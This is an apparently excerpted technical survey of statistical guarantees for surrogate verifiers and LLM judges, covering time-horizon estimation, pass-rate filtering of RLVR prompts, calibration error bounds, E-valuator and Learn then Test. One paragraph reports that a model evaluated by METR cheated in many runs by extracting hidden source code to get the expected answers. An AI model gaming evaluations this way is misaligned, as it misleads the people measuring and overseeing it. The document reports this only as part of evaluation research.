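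Every shift in the table has to be divided by b. For Opus 4.6, a uniform error of 0.05 could therefore put the estimated 50% horizon anywhere from about 8.6 to 16.8 hours, and the 80% horizon from about 39 minutes to 1 hour 54 minutes. The choice of curve-fitting method has an effect of similar size. When METR refitted the same runs with several reasonable methods, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2.

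Errors far from the crossing can also matter, because they affect the whole fitted curve. METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success and fitted the curve again. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the logistic curve shallow, which moved its 50% crossing to longer tasks. A surrogate that wrongly rejects a few very easy responses could therefore make a strong model's horizon look longer. The bound still holds, but ε has to include the error of the fit as well as the surrogate's.

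The true curve may also have flat stretches that a logistic fit does not show. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve shared by all models. They found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. The slope m is close to zero there, so even a small error can move the crossing a long way. For six models whose 50% horizons METR had estimated at 2 to 15 minutes, their fits gave substantially different horizons, some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

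METR (2026) measured how far an actual surrogate moves the estimate. The surrogate was the automated test-based grader of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. For reference, four people who maintain the software reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. The maintainers were inconsistent, accepting only 68% of human fixes that had already been merged. After an adjustment for this, the grader's pass rates were still on average 24 percentage points higher than theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the grader and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. METR is confident that the grader overstates horizons by a lot, but less confident in the exact figures, because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths and the fit has to extrapolate.

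The verdicts on a few long tasks can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating in many runs, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours with those runs scored as failures and over 270 hours with them scored as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

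### Keeping training prompts whose pass rate lies in a band

Developers who train models by RLVR often keep only prompts with a middling pass rate, and *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) explains why. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all incorrect. If the model answers a prompt N times with pass rate p, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, which is highest at p = 0.5. With eight answers, the chance is 99% at p = 0.5 and 57% at p = 0.1.

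The pass-rate bands vary a lot. *QUBRIC* (2026) keeps prompts with pass rates from 20% to 50%. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) tries each question 16 times and keeps those with pass rates from 1/16 to 15/16. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) keeps prompts with pass rates above zero and up to 80%, or up to 40% when selecting harder prompts.

Suppose a filter keeps prompts whose estimated pass rates fall in a band from a to b, and every estimate is within ε of the true rate. If the filter wrongly keeps or drops a prompt, the true and estimated rates are on opposite sides of an edge of the band, so the true rate is within ε of that edge. With a band of 20–50% and ε = 0.05, the filter can misclassify only prompts with true pass rates of 15–25% or 45–55%. A developer who wants to guarantee that every kept prompt's true rate is inside the band can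 keep only prompts with estimates from a + ε to b − ε.

This again fails near 0 and 1. If a is no larger than ε, even a prompt the model never solves may be included. One accepted answer proves that the pass rate is above zero when the verifier is the reference, but not when it is a surrogate. A surrogate that accepts each incorrect answer independently with probability 0.01 accepts at least one of 16 incorrect answers about 15% of the time.

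It is also hard to keep the error small on every prompt at once. Even with perfect verdicts, 16 attempts at a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.2 give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a set of 1,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from its mean, guarantees errors below 0.05 on every prompt with 95% confidence only after about 2,120 attempts per prompt.

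In practice, filters mislabel many prompts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared the difficulty labels of 1,023 training prompts across five random seeds. The filter flagged 218 prompts for removal under all five seeds and 404 under at least one, so the labels of 186 prompts depended on the seed. Dropping the 218 removed about 5% of the usable training signal and dropping the 404 removed about 28%, but the choice of labels didn't necessarily change accuracy on held-out problems by much.

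*QUBRIC* supports the same conclusion. Removing its filter lowered the score on a set of hard prompts by 6.8 percentage points, whereas three bands scored within 1.6 points of one another on a legal benchmark. The 10–30% band did worst overall, but it also left the fewest training examples.

A learned estimate of the pass rate can be good enough for choosing training prompts. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a critic (a model trained to predict success) selected prompts from 24 candidates at a time. This filter cut the share of groups with only wrong answers from 45% to 30% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy was 42.0% with the filter and 40.9% without it. So errors near the edges of a training band seem fairly harmless, certainly compared with errors in a published time horizon.

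### Why ECE is not a uniform error

ECE is an average, so it can be small while the gap at some scores is large. Suppose a surrogate is perfectly calibrated on 96% of responses, all of which score below 0.8. The other 4% score 0.9, but only 40% of them are correct. The ECE is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, while the largest gap is 0.5. A developer who accepts only scores above 0.857 would accept exactly the miscalibrated 4%.

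As with groups of prompts, errors at different difficulties can cancel in the ECE. If a surrogate gives every response the overall pass rate as its score, its estimated curve is flat and may never cross the chosen level. To bound the error in the estimated difficulty at which the curve crosses that level, a developer has to compare scores with reference verdicts at each difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian use the fact that the Brier score is twice the average loss over all levels q from 0 to 1. At level q, an incorrect response with a score above q has a loss of q, and a correct response with a score below q has a loss of 1 − q. A surrogate can therefore have a good Brier score and still do badly at the level a developer uses.

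Markov's inequality limits how many responses can have a large gap:

P(|c(S) − S| ≥ t) ≤ ECE/t.

At most a fraction ECE/t of responses can have a gap of at least t, because a larger fraction would by itself push the average gap above the ECE. With an ECE of 0.02, at most 20% of responses have a gap of 0.1 or more, and at most 4% have a gap of 0.5 or more. The surrogate in the example reaches the 4% limit. The inequality doesn't show which responses have large gaps, and those responses may all score just above the acceptance threshold.

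We need two more assumptions to get from ECE to a uniform error. The first is that the gap changes by at most K per unit of score (a Lipschitz condition). The second is that scores have a density of at least d everywhere from 0 to 1, so any interval of length w in that range contains at least a share dw of the responses.

Let G be the largest gap. At a distance r from the score where it occurs, the gap is still at least G − Kr. The area under this sloping line is at least G²/(2K), even if the largest gap is at 0 or 1 and the line has room on only one side. The ECE is at least d times that area, so

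G ≤ √(2K × ECE/d).

This holds if K is at least 2 × ECE/d. If K is smaller, the line may not reach zero within the range of scores, and the limit is 2 × ECE/d instead.

With K = 1, d = 0.5 and an ECE of 0.02, the largest gap is at most 0.28. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 with the same K and d requires an ECE of 0.000625. Either condition can easily fail. A judge that gives nearly every response a score close to 0 or 1 has almost no density in between, and no finite sample can rule out a sudden jump in the gap. For a surrogate with only a few possible scores, the largest gap is at most the ECE divided by the share of responses with the rarest score. In the example with three scores, this limit is 0.048/0.2 = 0.24, and the actual largest gap is 0.10.

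### What ECE bounds at an acceptance threshold

Let τ be the threshold that follows from the gains and losses, such as 0.857, and let c(s) be the true share correct at score s. The surrogate's estimate of c(s) is s itself. If c(s) and s differ by at most ε at every score, and c(s) crosses τ at score s*, then s* is within ε of τ. This bound has no slope term because the estimated curve is the diagonal, whose slope is always 1.

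Rothblum and Yona derived the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret when the developer knows only a limit on the miscalibration. They did this first for a limit on the ECE and then for a limit on the largest gap, which is the stronger requirement. When one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, their threshold shifts so that the less harmful kind happens more often. In their medical example, that means treating some patients with predicted risks just below 0.05. For a verifier whose wrong acceptances do much more harm than its wrong rejections, the same reasoning leads to a threshold somewhat above 0.857.

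ECE alone does limit the average loss from using τ as the threshold. With gain P and loss L as before, accepting a response with score s yields (P + L)(c(s) − τ) on average. If the surrogate's decision is wrong, s and c(s) are on opposite sides of τ, so the mistake loses at most (P + L)|c(s) − s|. Averaged over all responses, the developer loses at most (P + L) × ECE compared with the best rule that uses only the scores. In the three-score example with P = 1 and L = 6, this limit is 0.336 per response. The actual loss is 0.02, because the surrogate wrongly accepts the 40% of responses that score 0.9, and each of them loses 0.05 on average.

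ECE also limits the error in the precision of the accepted set, meaning the share of accepted responses that are correct. Suppose the developer accepts a share α of responses and estimates their precision by averaging their scores. Whether a response is accepted depends only on its score, so the error is the average of c(S) − S over accepted responses. Their total contribution to the ECE can't exceed the whole, so

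|estimated precision − true precision| ≤ ECE/α.

With an ECE of 0.02 and 10% of responses accepted, the error can reach 0.2. An accepted set with an average score of 0.95 might be only 75% correct, with five times as many wrong answers as the scores imply. The error reaches this limit when all the miscalibration is in the accepted set. In the three-score example, the accepted 40% have an estimated precision of 0.90 and a true precision of 0.85, so the error is 0.05, below the limit of 0.048/0.4 = 0.12. To guarantee a precision within δ of the estimate, the ECE has to be at most δα, so stricter thresholds need better calibration.

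Scores can also provide an estimate of the false-accept rate without any reference verdicts. Let A be 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the others. The estimated and true rates are

estimated: E[(1 − S)A]/E[1 − S],

true: E[(1 − c(S))A]/E[1 − c(S)].

The two numerators differ by at most the ECE, and so do the two denominators. The true denominator is P(Y = 0), the share of incorrect responses. Because the estimated rate is at most 1, an error in the denominator adds no more to the total error than an equal error in the numerator. The total error is therefore at most 2 × ECE/P(Y = 0). By the same argument, the error in the false-reject rate is at most 2 × ECE/P(Y = 1).

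The factor of 2 is unnecessary because both errors come from the same gaps and partly offset each other. If r is the estimated false-accept rate, then r minus the true rate equals E[(c(S) − S)(A − r)]/P(Y = 0). Since A − r is at most 1 in absolute value, the error is at most ECE/P(Y = 0).

| Three-score example | Estimated from scores | True | Limit on the error | Limit without the factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
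| False-accept rate | 8.0% | 10.9% | 17.5 points | 8.8 points |
| False-reject rate | 28.0% | 24.8% | 21.2 points | 10.6 points |

The false-accept limit is much weaker for a strong model. If 95% of responses are correct and the ECE is 0.02, even the tighter version allows an error of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. Even a tight limit guarantees only that the estimated rate is accurate, so a perfectly calibrated surrogate can still reject most correct responses.

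These are averages over all responses, and a single batch can differ greatly from them. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, studied how to make the shortest list of candidates that contains k qualified ones on average. They proved that if the scores are perfectly calibrated, a threshold (with random choice among ties) gives the shortest lists on average of any rule that uses only the scores, but they gave an example in which the threshold fails for particular pools.

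In their example, candidates of type A are always qualified and candidates of type B are qualified with probability k/m, where m is the size of the pool. A calibrated classifier that doesn't separate the types gives them all the same score. With m = 100 and k = 10, a pool containing only type A needs a list of 10 and a pool containing only type B needs all 100. The scores are identical in both pools, so the classifier produces lists of the same length, and that length is off by at least 45 in one of them. A surrogate verifier could have the same problem with a batch of answers to a single prompt.

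All these limits also assume that the source of responses stays the same, which is one reason some algorithms update the threshold as responses arrive.

### Ranking candidates

A uniform error bound also helps when a developer only needs the surrogate to pick the best of several candidates. In that case, the scores don't have to be accurate as probabilities. *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenPB, a method for robots in which a model proposes several actions and then scores each one. The score is based on the log-probability that the model assigns to the action, and is meant to approximate the true log-probability of that action in expert demonstrations.

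Their theorem is that the ranking is correct if every estimated log-probability is off by less than half the smallest difference between two candidates' true log-probabilities. If each error is at most ε and the true difference is γ, the errors can lower the better candidate's estimate by at most ε and raise the worse one's by at most ε. The estimated difference is then at least γ − 2ε, which is positive when ε < γ/2. For example, if two candidates have true probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, their log-probabilities differ by ln 2 = 0.69. The model ranks them correctly if each log-probability is off by less than 0.35, so each probability is off by less than a factor of 1.41.

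The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a model that halves every probability has a log error of 0.69 on every action but still ranks all the actions correctly.

The theorem as stated has the same problem as ECE. Its error is an average over the situations the robot may face, but its conclusion is that the ranking is correct in all of them. The average can be small even when the error in a rare situation is large enough to make the ranking wrong. The argument has to use the largest error over all situations, as Zhao and colleagues do in a related result for models that cannot match the true distribution exactly.

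"Better" here means more likely in expert demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues assume separately that likelier actions are more useful, which they acknowledge the theorem doesn't establish. In their experiments, choosing among candidate actions raised success rates by 2.7 percentage points in simulation and 17.1 points on real robots, compared with taking a single action from the same model.

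## Calibrated scores that still give wrong decisions: counterexamples and tests

A perfectly calibrated surrogate has an ECE of zero, and the limits that depend on ECE are also zero. A developer can still choose a bad threshold by reading the score as an error rate. Rejecting every response that scores 0.01 or less can reject more than 1% of the correct responses, and in one simple case it rejects half of them. To limit an error rate, a developer needs either the whole distribution of calibrated scores or a set of labelled responses.

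### Why a score of 0.01 is not a 1% error rate

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give the counterexample. A perfectly calibrated surrogate gives 99% of responses a score of 0.005 and the other 1% a score of 0.5. A developer who wants to reject at most 1% of correct responses rejects everything that scores 0.01 or less. For 100,000 responses, the result is:

| Score | Responses | Correct | Decision |
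|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99,000 | 495 | reject |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | accept |

The rule rejects 495 of the 995 correct responses, a false-reject rate of 49.7%. The score doesn't measure this rate, because it is the share of responses with that score that are correct. Only one low-scoring response in 200 is correct, but there are so many low-scoring responses that they include about half of all correct ones.

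The developer could have worked this out without any reference verdicts. For a calibrated surrogate, the score-based estimate of the false-reject rate from the previous section is exact. Here it is the average of S over all responses, counting rejected responses only, divided by the average of S:

(0.99 × 0.005)/(0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.00495/0.00995 = 0.497.

The same formula shows when the developer's rule is safe. Suppose the rule rejects every response with a score of at most α, and these make up a share R of all responses. At most a fraction α of them are correct, so with a pass rate of π,

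false-reject rate ≤ αR/π.

The rule stays within its 1% limit whenever the share of responses it rejects, R, is no larger than the pass rate, π. In the counterexample, R is 99.5 times π. The risk of exceeding the limit is greatest on hard problems, where correct responses are rare.

To reject only 1% of the correct responses in this example, the developer could reject about 2% of the low-scoring group at random and accept everything else.

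A threshold of 0.01 may still be right for another purpose. If accepting a correct response gains 99 and accepting an incorrect one loses 1, the break-even score is 0.01. Accepting a response from the low group then yields 0.005 × 99 − 0.995 = −0.5 on average, so the best rule rejects the whole group, which includes half of all correct responses. Maximising the average payoff therefore doesn't guarantee that either error rate is low.

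### How E-valuator limits false rejects

Sadhuka and colleagues designed E-valuator for AI agents that work in steps, such as running a search or writing a line of reasoning. A surrogate scores the attempt after every step so that the developer can stop failing attempts early. Checking at every step creates more chances to reject a good attempt. If a successful attempt has ten steps and an independent 5% chance of rejection at each, the chance that it is rejected at some point is about 40%.

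E-valuator replaces the score with a density ratio, which is how many times likelier the scores so far are in a failed attempt than in a successful one. To estimate it, the developer trains a simple classifier (logistic regression in the experiments) for each step. If g is the classifier's estimated probability of success given the scores so far, Bayes' rule gives

density ratio = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

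The second factor adjusts for the pass rate, which the 0.01 rule leaves out. In the counterexample, a score of 0.005 gives a ratio of 199 × 0.01005 = 2.0, which is only weak evidence of failure.

If the ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would give the threshold. In a successful attempt, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, regardless of the number of steps. Limiting this probability to 1% therefore requires a threshold of 100. In the counterexample, a response would need a score of about 0.0001 to reach a ratio of 100, so the rule would reject nothing.

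Because estimated ratios are not exact, E-valuator sets the threshold from a second set of labelled attempts. For each of the n successful attempts in this set, the developer records the largest ratio at any step. The threshold is the kth smallest of these n values, and E-valuator stops a new attempt as soon as its ratio exceeds the threshold. The threshold is too low if it is below the level that a share 1 − α of successful attempts never exceed. This happens only if at least k of the n values are below that level, which has probability at most P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k). The developer uses the smallest k for which this bound is at most a chosen δ.

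With probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled sample, the false-reject rate is then at most α. This holds even if the density ratios are badly wrong, though the method then catches fewer failures. The guarantee requires at least ln δ/ln(1 − α) successful attempts, because with fewer, even the largest recorded value might be too low.

### E-valuator on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three mathematics datasets and three question-answering datasets, using two tool-calling agents and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. The surrogate was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which gave a probability of success after each tool call, or a model trained to score reasoning steps. They calibrated on 20% of each dataset and tested on the rest, over 50 random splits.

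The E-valuator paper compares its method with thresholds on the raw scores, on recalibrated scores and on density ratios using a randomised form of Ville's inequality. It also tests the labelled-threshold method on raw scores instead of the density ratio, and calls this version the PAC ("probably approximately correct") verifier. The results below are for HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a false-reject limit of 0.40. Power is the share of failed attempts that the method rejects, or one minus the false-accept rate.

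| Method | False-reject rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Density ratio, Ville threshold | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Raw scores, threshold from labels | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The raw scores caught slightly more failures than E-valuator but rejected almost twice as many successful attempts. Setting the threshold from labels was enough to stay within the limit, but adding the density ratio more than doubled the power. A developer who can't accept losing two in five correct results would need a limit stricter than 0.40, which would lower the power.

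Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated the verifier's scores with isotonic regression, which maps them through the increasing function that best fits the labelled outcomes. They then rejected any attempt whose recalibrated score fell below the chosen limit on the false-reject rate, but the actual rate still exceeded that limit. On the MATH dataset with a limit of 0.5, the recalibrated verifier stopped failed attempts earlier than E-valuator did, but only by exceeding the limit.

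E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six datasets at every level tested. On MATH, stopping doubtful attempts early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The raw, recalibrated and PAC verifiers each needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy.

A lower limit requires many more labelled attempts. Sadhuka and colleagues set α to nine tenths of the limit and δ to one tenth, so that the overall chance of rejecting a successful attempt, including the risk of an unlucky calibration sample, stays below the limit. Their formula requires 8 successful attempts to set the threshold for a limit of 0.40, 116 for a limit of 0.05 and 765 for a limit of 0.01. They found that a few hundred labelled attempts in total gave good results, while 100 made both error rates vary more between splits.

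### Useless, badly ranked and individually wrong scores

A surrogate that gives every response the overall pass rate as its score is calibrated, but its density ratio is always 1. To hold false rejects to 1%, the developer can only reject 1% of responses at random, which catches 1% of the incorrect ones.

Calibration and ranking are also separate properties. Ranking is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. In the tests by Sadhuka and colleagues, the surrogates for the medical dataset MedQA and for MATH had almost the same AUC, 0.700 and 0.692, but their ECEs were 0.021 and 0.184. The surrogate for the grade-school mathematics dataset GSM8K had an ECE of 0.053 but a lower AUC than either, 0.602. A developer who used ECE to choose between the MATH and GSM8K surrogates would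 pick the GSM8K one, which is worse at separating correct responses from incorrect ones.

Rounding can also remove information about ranking. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that choose among options described in text and give each option a probability. One of them, Jev, rounds its probabilities to two decimals. About three quarters of its answers give one option exactly 1.00, so no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that group.

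A calibrated score can still be wrong for an individual case. Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, explain why past data usually can't fix this. Estimating a probability from frequencies requires many identical cases, but each patient or flight occurs only once. They cite earlier results showing that often the only interval a forecaster can guarantee will contain each individual's true probability is the one from 0 to 1. They also prove that, for any action whose loss depends on the outcome, if the true probability is outside the stated interval, the decision-maker's true expected loss is outside the forecast range too.

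Whether a surrogate verifier's score can be a true probability depends on what the score describes. If the reference is a proof checker, a given proof either passes or fails. A score of 0.9 can describe how often proofs with similar scores pass, but it can't be the true probability for any one of them. The pass rate on a single prompt is easier to check, because a model can answer the same prompt many times.

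Zhao and Ermon propose using bets to compensate for wrong individual forecasts. In their example, Alice gains $10 if a product works and loses $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance, so she expects to gain $4. She agrees to pay the forecaster $6 if it works and receive $6 if it doesn't, which is a fair bet at 50%. She now gains $4 either way, even if the forecast is wrong. If the true chance is 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average. Zhao and Ermon give an algorithm that adjusts the forecasts so that the forecaster's average loss over many such bets tends to zero, even if some customers try to exploit it. Individual forecasts can still be wrong, but the forecaster bears the risk and can spread it over many customers.

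### What miscalibration does to the best threshold

Real surrogates are miscalibrated, and developers may know only roughly by how much. In that case, Rothblum and Yona recommend the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference in average payoff between the best threshold in hindsight and the chosen one.

When the limit ε applies to the gap at every score, a short calculation gives the threshold. Regret is an average over scores, so it is largest when all responses have the single worst score. Take a verifier whose wrong acceptances lose six times what correct ones gain, so the break-even level τ is 6/7, or 0.857. With a threshold of j, the two worst cases are:

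- The surrogate accepts responses that score just above j, but only a share j − ε are correct. The loss is 7(τ − j + ε) per response.
- The surrogate rejects responses that score j, but a share j + ε are correct, or all of them if j + ε exceeds 1. The loss is 7(j + ε − τ), and never more than 7(1 − τ) = 1.

If ε is at most 1/7, the two losses are equal at j = τ, so the developer should keep the ordinary threshold. If ε is 0.2, they are equal at j = 2τ − 1 + ε = 0.914, and raising the threshold from 0.857 to 0.914 reduces the worst loss from 1.4 to 1.0. Miscalibration therefore justifies a stricter threshold only when it is larger than the distance from the break-even level to 1.

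Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on predictions of adverse events after traumatic brain injury and found natural cases in which the adjusted threshold gave better decisions.

They also discuss a simpler test from medicine, which compares a predictor with treating everyone and with treating no one. The three-score surrogate from the first section fails it because, at a threshold of 0.857, it loses an average of 0.02 per response, while rejecting everything would lose nothing. A perfectly calibrated surrogate can't fail this test, because the break-even threshold picks the better action at every score.

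### Setting a threshold from labelled responses

A developer can avoid relying on calibration by using labelled responses to choose a threshold. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold at which the accepted responses in the sample meet a target accuracy. Brom and Weigang tested this for several targets, repeating each evaluation on thousands of calibration samples. The method failed to provide the required accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. They explain that the true accuracy at the chosen threshold tends to be close to the target, so accuracy on new data meets the target only about half the time.

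Learn then Test met the guarantee in all 190 cases. It starts from the strictest threshold with enough labelled responses above it and tests whether accuracy above that threshold could be below the target. If n labelled responses are above the threshold and c of them are correct, the test passes when P(Bin(n, target) ≥ c) is at most δ. The procedure then moves to the next lower threshold, and it stops at the first failure. For a target of 95% and δ = 0.05, a threshold that accepts 200 labelled responses passes with at most 4 errors, whereas the obvious method would allow 10. The procedure needs no correction for repeated testing, because it can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ.

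Brom and Weigang also tested a Bayesian rule that examines every threshold and keeps the lowest one that qualifies. The average number of responses it accepted was higher than Learn then Test's in 128 evaluations and never lower, but the rule lacks Learn then Test's guarantee.

Other methods use a Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact upper confidence limit on an error rate. If none of m accepted responses is wrong, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/m). Learn then Test uses the same binomial calculation, so the methods differ mainly in how they allow for trying several thresholds. The standard version of *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) divides δ among up to 20 candidate thresholds. With 20 thresholds, certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence requires at least 51 labelled responses above the threshold, even if all of them are correct. A single threshold fixed in advance would need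 22.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates two thresholds for an LLM judge of factual answers. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. With about 1,000 calibration labels and a 20% error limit, one judge gave verdicts on 82% of answers in the Natural Questions dataset when it could search, compared with 7% when it could not. With a 5% limit, the same judge gave almost no verdicts on that dataset.

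This method's guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches over many pairs for the one that accepts the most. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a corrected version that divides δ by the number of pairs, which is a million if each threshold has 1,000 possible values.

The following table gives the smallest sample that could certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence under each approach.

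| Approach | Rate it limits | Smallest possible sample |
|---|---|---|
| Order statistic, as in E-valuator | Correct responses rejected | 59 correct responses |
| Learn then Test | Errors among accepted responses | 59 accepted, no errors |
| Clopper–Pearson, 20 thresholds | Errors among accepted responses | 117 accepted, no errors |
| Clopper–Pearson, a million pairs | Errors among accepted verdicts | 328 accepted, no errors |

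These counts exclude labelled responses that don't qualify. If a threshold accepts a tenth of responses, the developer needs about 590 labels to get 59 accepted ones. Checking a limit on false rejects is hardest when correct responses are rare. In the counterexample with a pass rate of about 1%, checking a 1% limit would require 299 correct responses, or about 30,000 labels if responses are sampled at random.

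### Order statistics on 100 Putnam solutions

Developers can sometimes obtain correct examples without searching through a model's output. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calibrated the proof-checking tool OSVerify on 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One part of the tool proposes possible errors, and another votes 16 times on whether each is real and serious. The score is the largest number of votes for any one error, so here a high score means the proof is probably wrong.

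With δ = 0.10, the order-statistic method uses the 99th smallest of the 100 scores for a 5% limit on false rejects and the 95th smallest for a 10% limit. Nie and colleagues tested the tool on 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to other problems and compared it with simple voting, in which the same language model judges each whole proof 16 times.

| Limit | Method | Valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions rejected |
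|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Voting | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

Voting rejected nothing at the 5% limit because at least two of the 100 valid calibration solutions had received all 16 votes for rejection, and no score could exceed that. When Nie and colleagues chose the threshold on the test solutions instead, voting rejected 38% of invalid solutions at the same limit. Tuning on the test set can therefore make a surrogate look much more useful than it would be in practice.

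The test is too small to confirm the 5% limit, since 2 rejections out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The valid solutions were official ones, while the invalid ones came from AI models, so the false-reject rate for correct AI-written proofs could be different.

Even when a verifier rejects few valid proofs, most of the proofs it accepts may be wrong. Suppose 1% of candidate proofs are valid and OSVerify has the error rates measured at the 5% limit. Only about 4% of the accepted proofs would be valid, so experts would review about 24 proofs for every valid one, compared with 100 if they reviewed everything. Learn then Test would limit the errors among accepted proofs instead, but it could reject most of the valid ones.

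### What the guarantees average over

All these guarantees can fail if the calibration sample is unlucky, which happens with probability at most δ. This probability is taken over all calibration samples, including those from which the method certifies no threshold. Balaji points out that if a method issues a certificate with probability F, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/F. If F is no larger than δ, every issued certificate could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

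This can happen with realistic sample sizes. In Balaji's simulations, the standard Clopper–Pearson method produced a wrong certificate in at most 0.3% of calibration samples. But in one setting it issued a certificate in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Most of the wrong ones exceeded the error limit only slightly.

Balaji then tested seven small open models on GSM8K, using 67 to 158 labelled problems for each. The error limit was three quarters of the model's ordinary error rate. The standard method issued certificates in 10% of trials on average. A version of Learn then Test with thresholds fixed in advance, starting at a size where certification is possible, raised this to 28% and increased the average share of responses accepted from 5% to 16%.

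The guarantees also average over all responses from the calibration source, so error rates can be higher for a particular prompt, subject or language. Brom and Weigang used English data to set a threshold for Jev that promised 95% accuracy, but the promise held in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Balaji moved thresholds from GSM8K to other reasoning tasks. The error among accepted responses exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the limit allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. But when Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, the average error stayed below the limit even though many of the retrieved pages had changed.

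Choosing responses by their scores also changes the source. Balaji had two models write up to 32 answers per problem, kept the one with the highest score and applied a threshold calibrated on ordinary answers. With 32 answers, the error among accepted responses rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the limit in three of the four combinations of model and score where the method issued certificates often enough to measure. Calibrating on answers selected the same way restores the guarantee, but in three of the four main combinations the method then accepted at most 0.5% of responses on average. All these thresholds stay fixed after calibration, unlike those in two-threshold policies that keep adjusting as responses arrive.

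## How many labels it takes to measure calibration error

The limits on pass rates, precision and error rates in the earlier sections all use the true ECE, which a developer has to estimate from audit labels. This takes many labels because ECE averages the absolute values of the calibration gaps, so sampling errors in different gaps don't cancel out. A developer who only wants to know how far off the estimated pass rate is can measure the mean residual instead, which takes far fewer labels.

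### Wide bins hide error and sparse bins create it

Binned ECE can miss calibration error even with unlimited labels. Suppose a surrogate's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of the responses that score between 0 and 0.1, 5% are correct whatever the exact score. Between 0.1 and 0.2, 15% are correct, and so on up to 95%. The average gap between a score and the share correct at that score is 0.025. But in each of ten equal-width bins, the mean score equals the share correct, so the binned ECE is zero.

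Twenty bins would find the whole 0.025, because within each of the ten bins the gap changes sign only at the middle.

Narrower bins contain fewer labels, however, which inflates the measured error. Suppose a second surrogate has the same spread of scores but perfect calibration. With 250 labels and ten bins, each bin has about 25 labels, so the share correct in a bin near 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.1. The measured ECE over all ten bins averages about 0.06, although the true value is zero. With 2,500 labels, it averages about 0.02. This average is roughly 0.31√(B/m) for B bins and m labels, so using 100 bins with 2,500 labels brings it back to 0.06.

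Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, call these two effects the binning bias and the statistical bias. They prove that the binned ECE of a sample is, on average, at least as high as the binned ECE of the whole source. The binned ECE of the whole source is at most the true ECE, so a measured ECE can be too high or too low.

### The cube-root rate

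If the share correct, c(s), changes by at most L per unit of score, Futami and Fujisawa's limit on the expected error with equal-width bins is

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/m).

Adding bins shrinks the first term but increases the second. The best number of bins is proportional to m^(1/3). With that number, the limit falls as m^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels. With L = 1, the best choice for 250 labels is 14 bins, which gives a limit of 0.42, and for 2,500 labels it is 31 bins, which gives 0.20. Actual errors can be much smaller, as with the calibrated surrogate above, but guaranteeing an error of at most 0.02 this way would take about 2.3 million labels.

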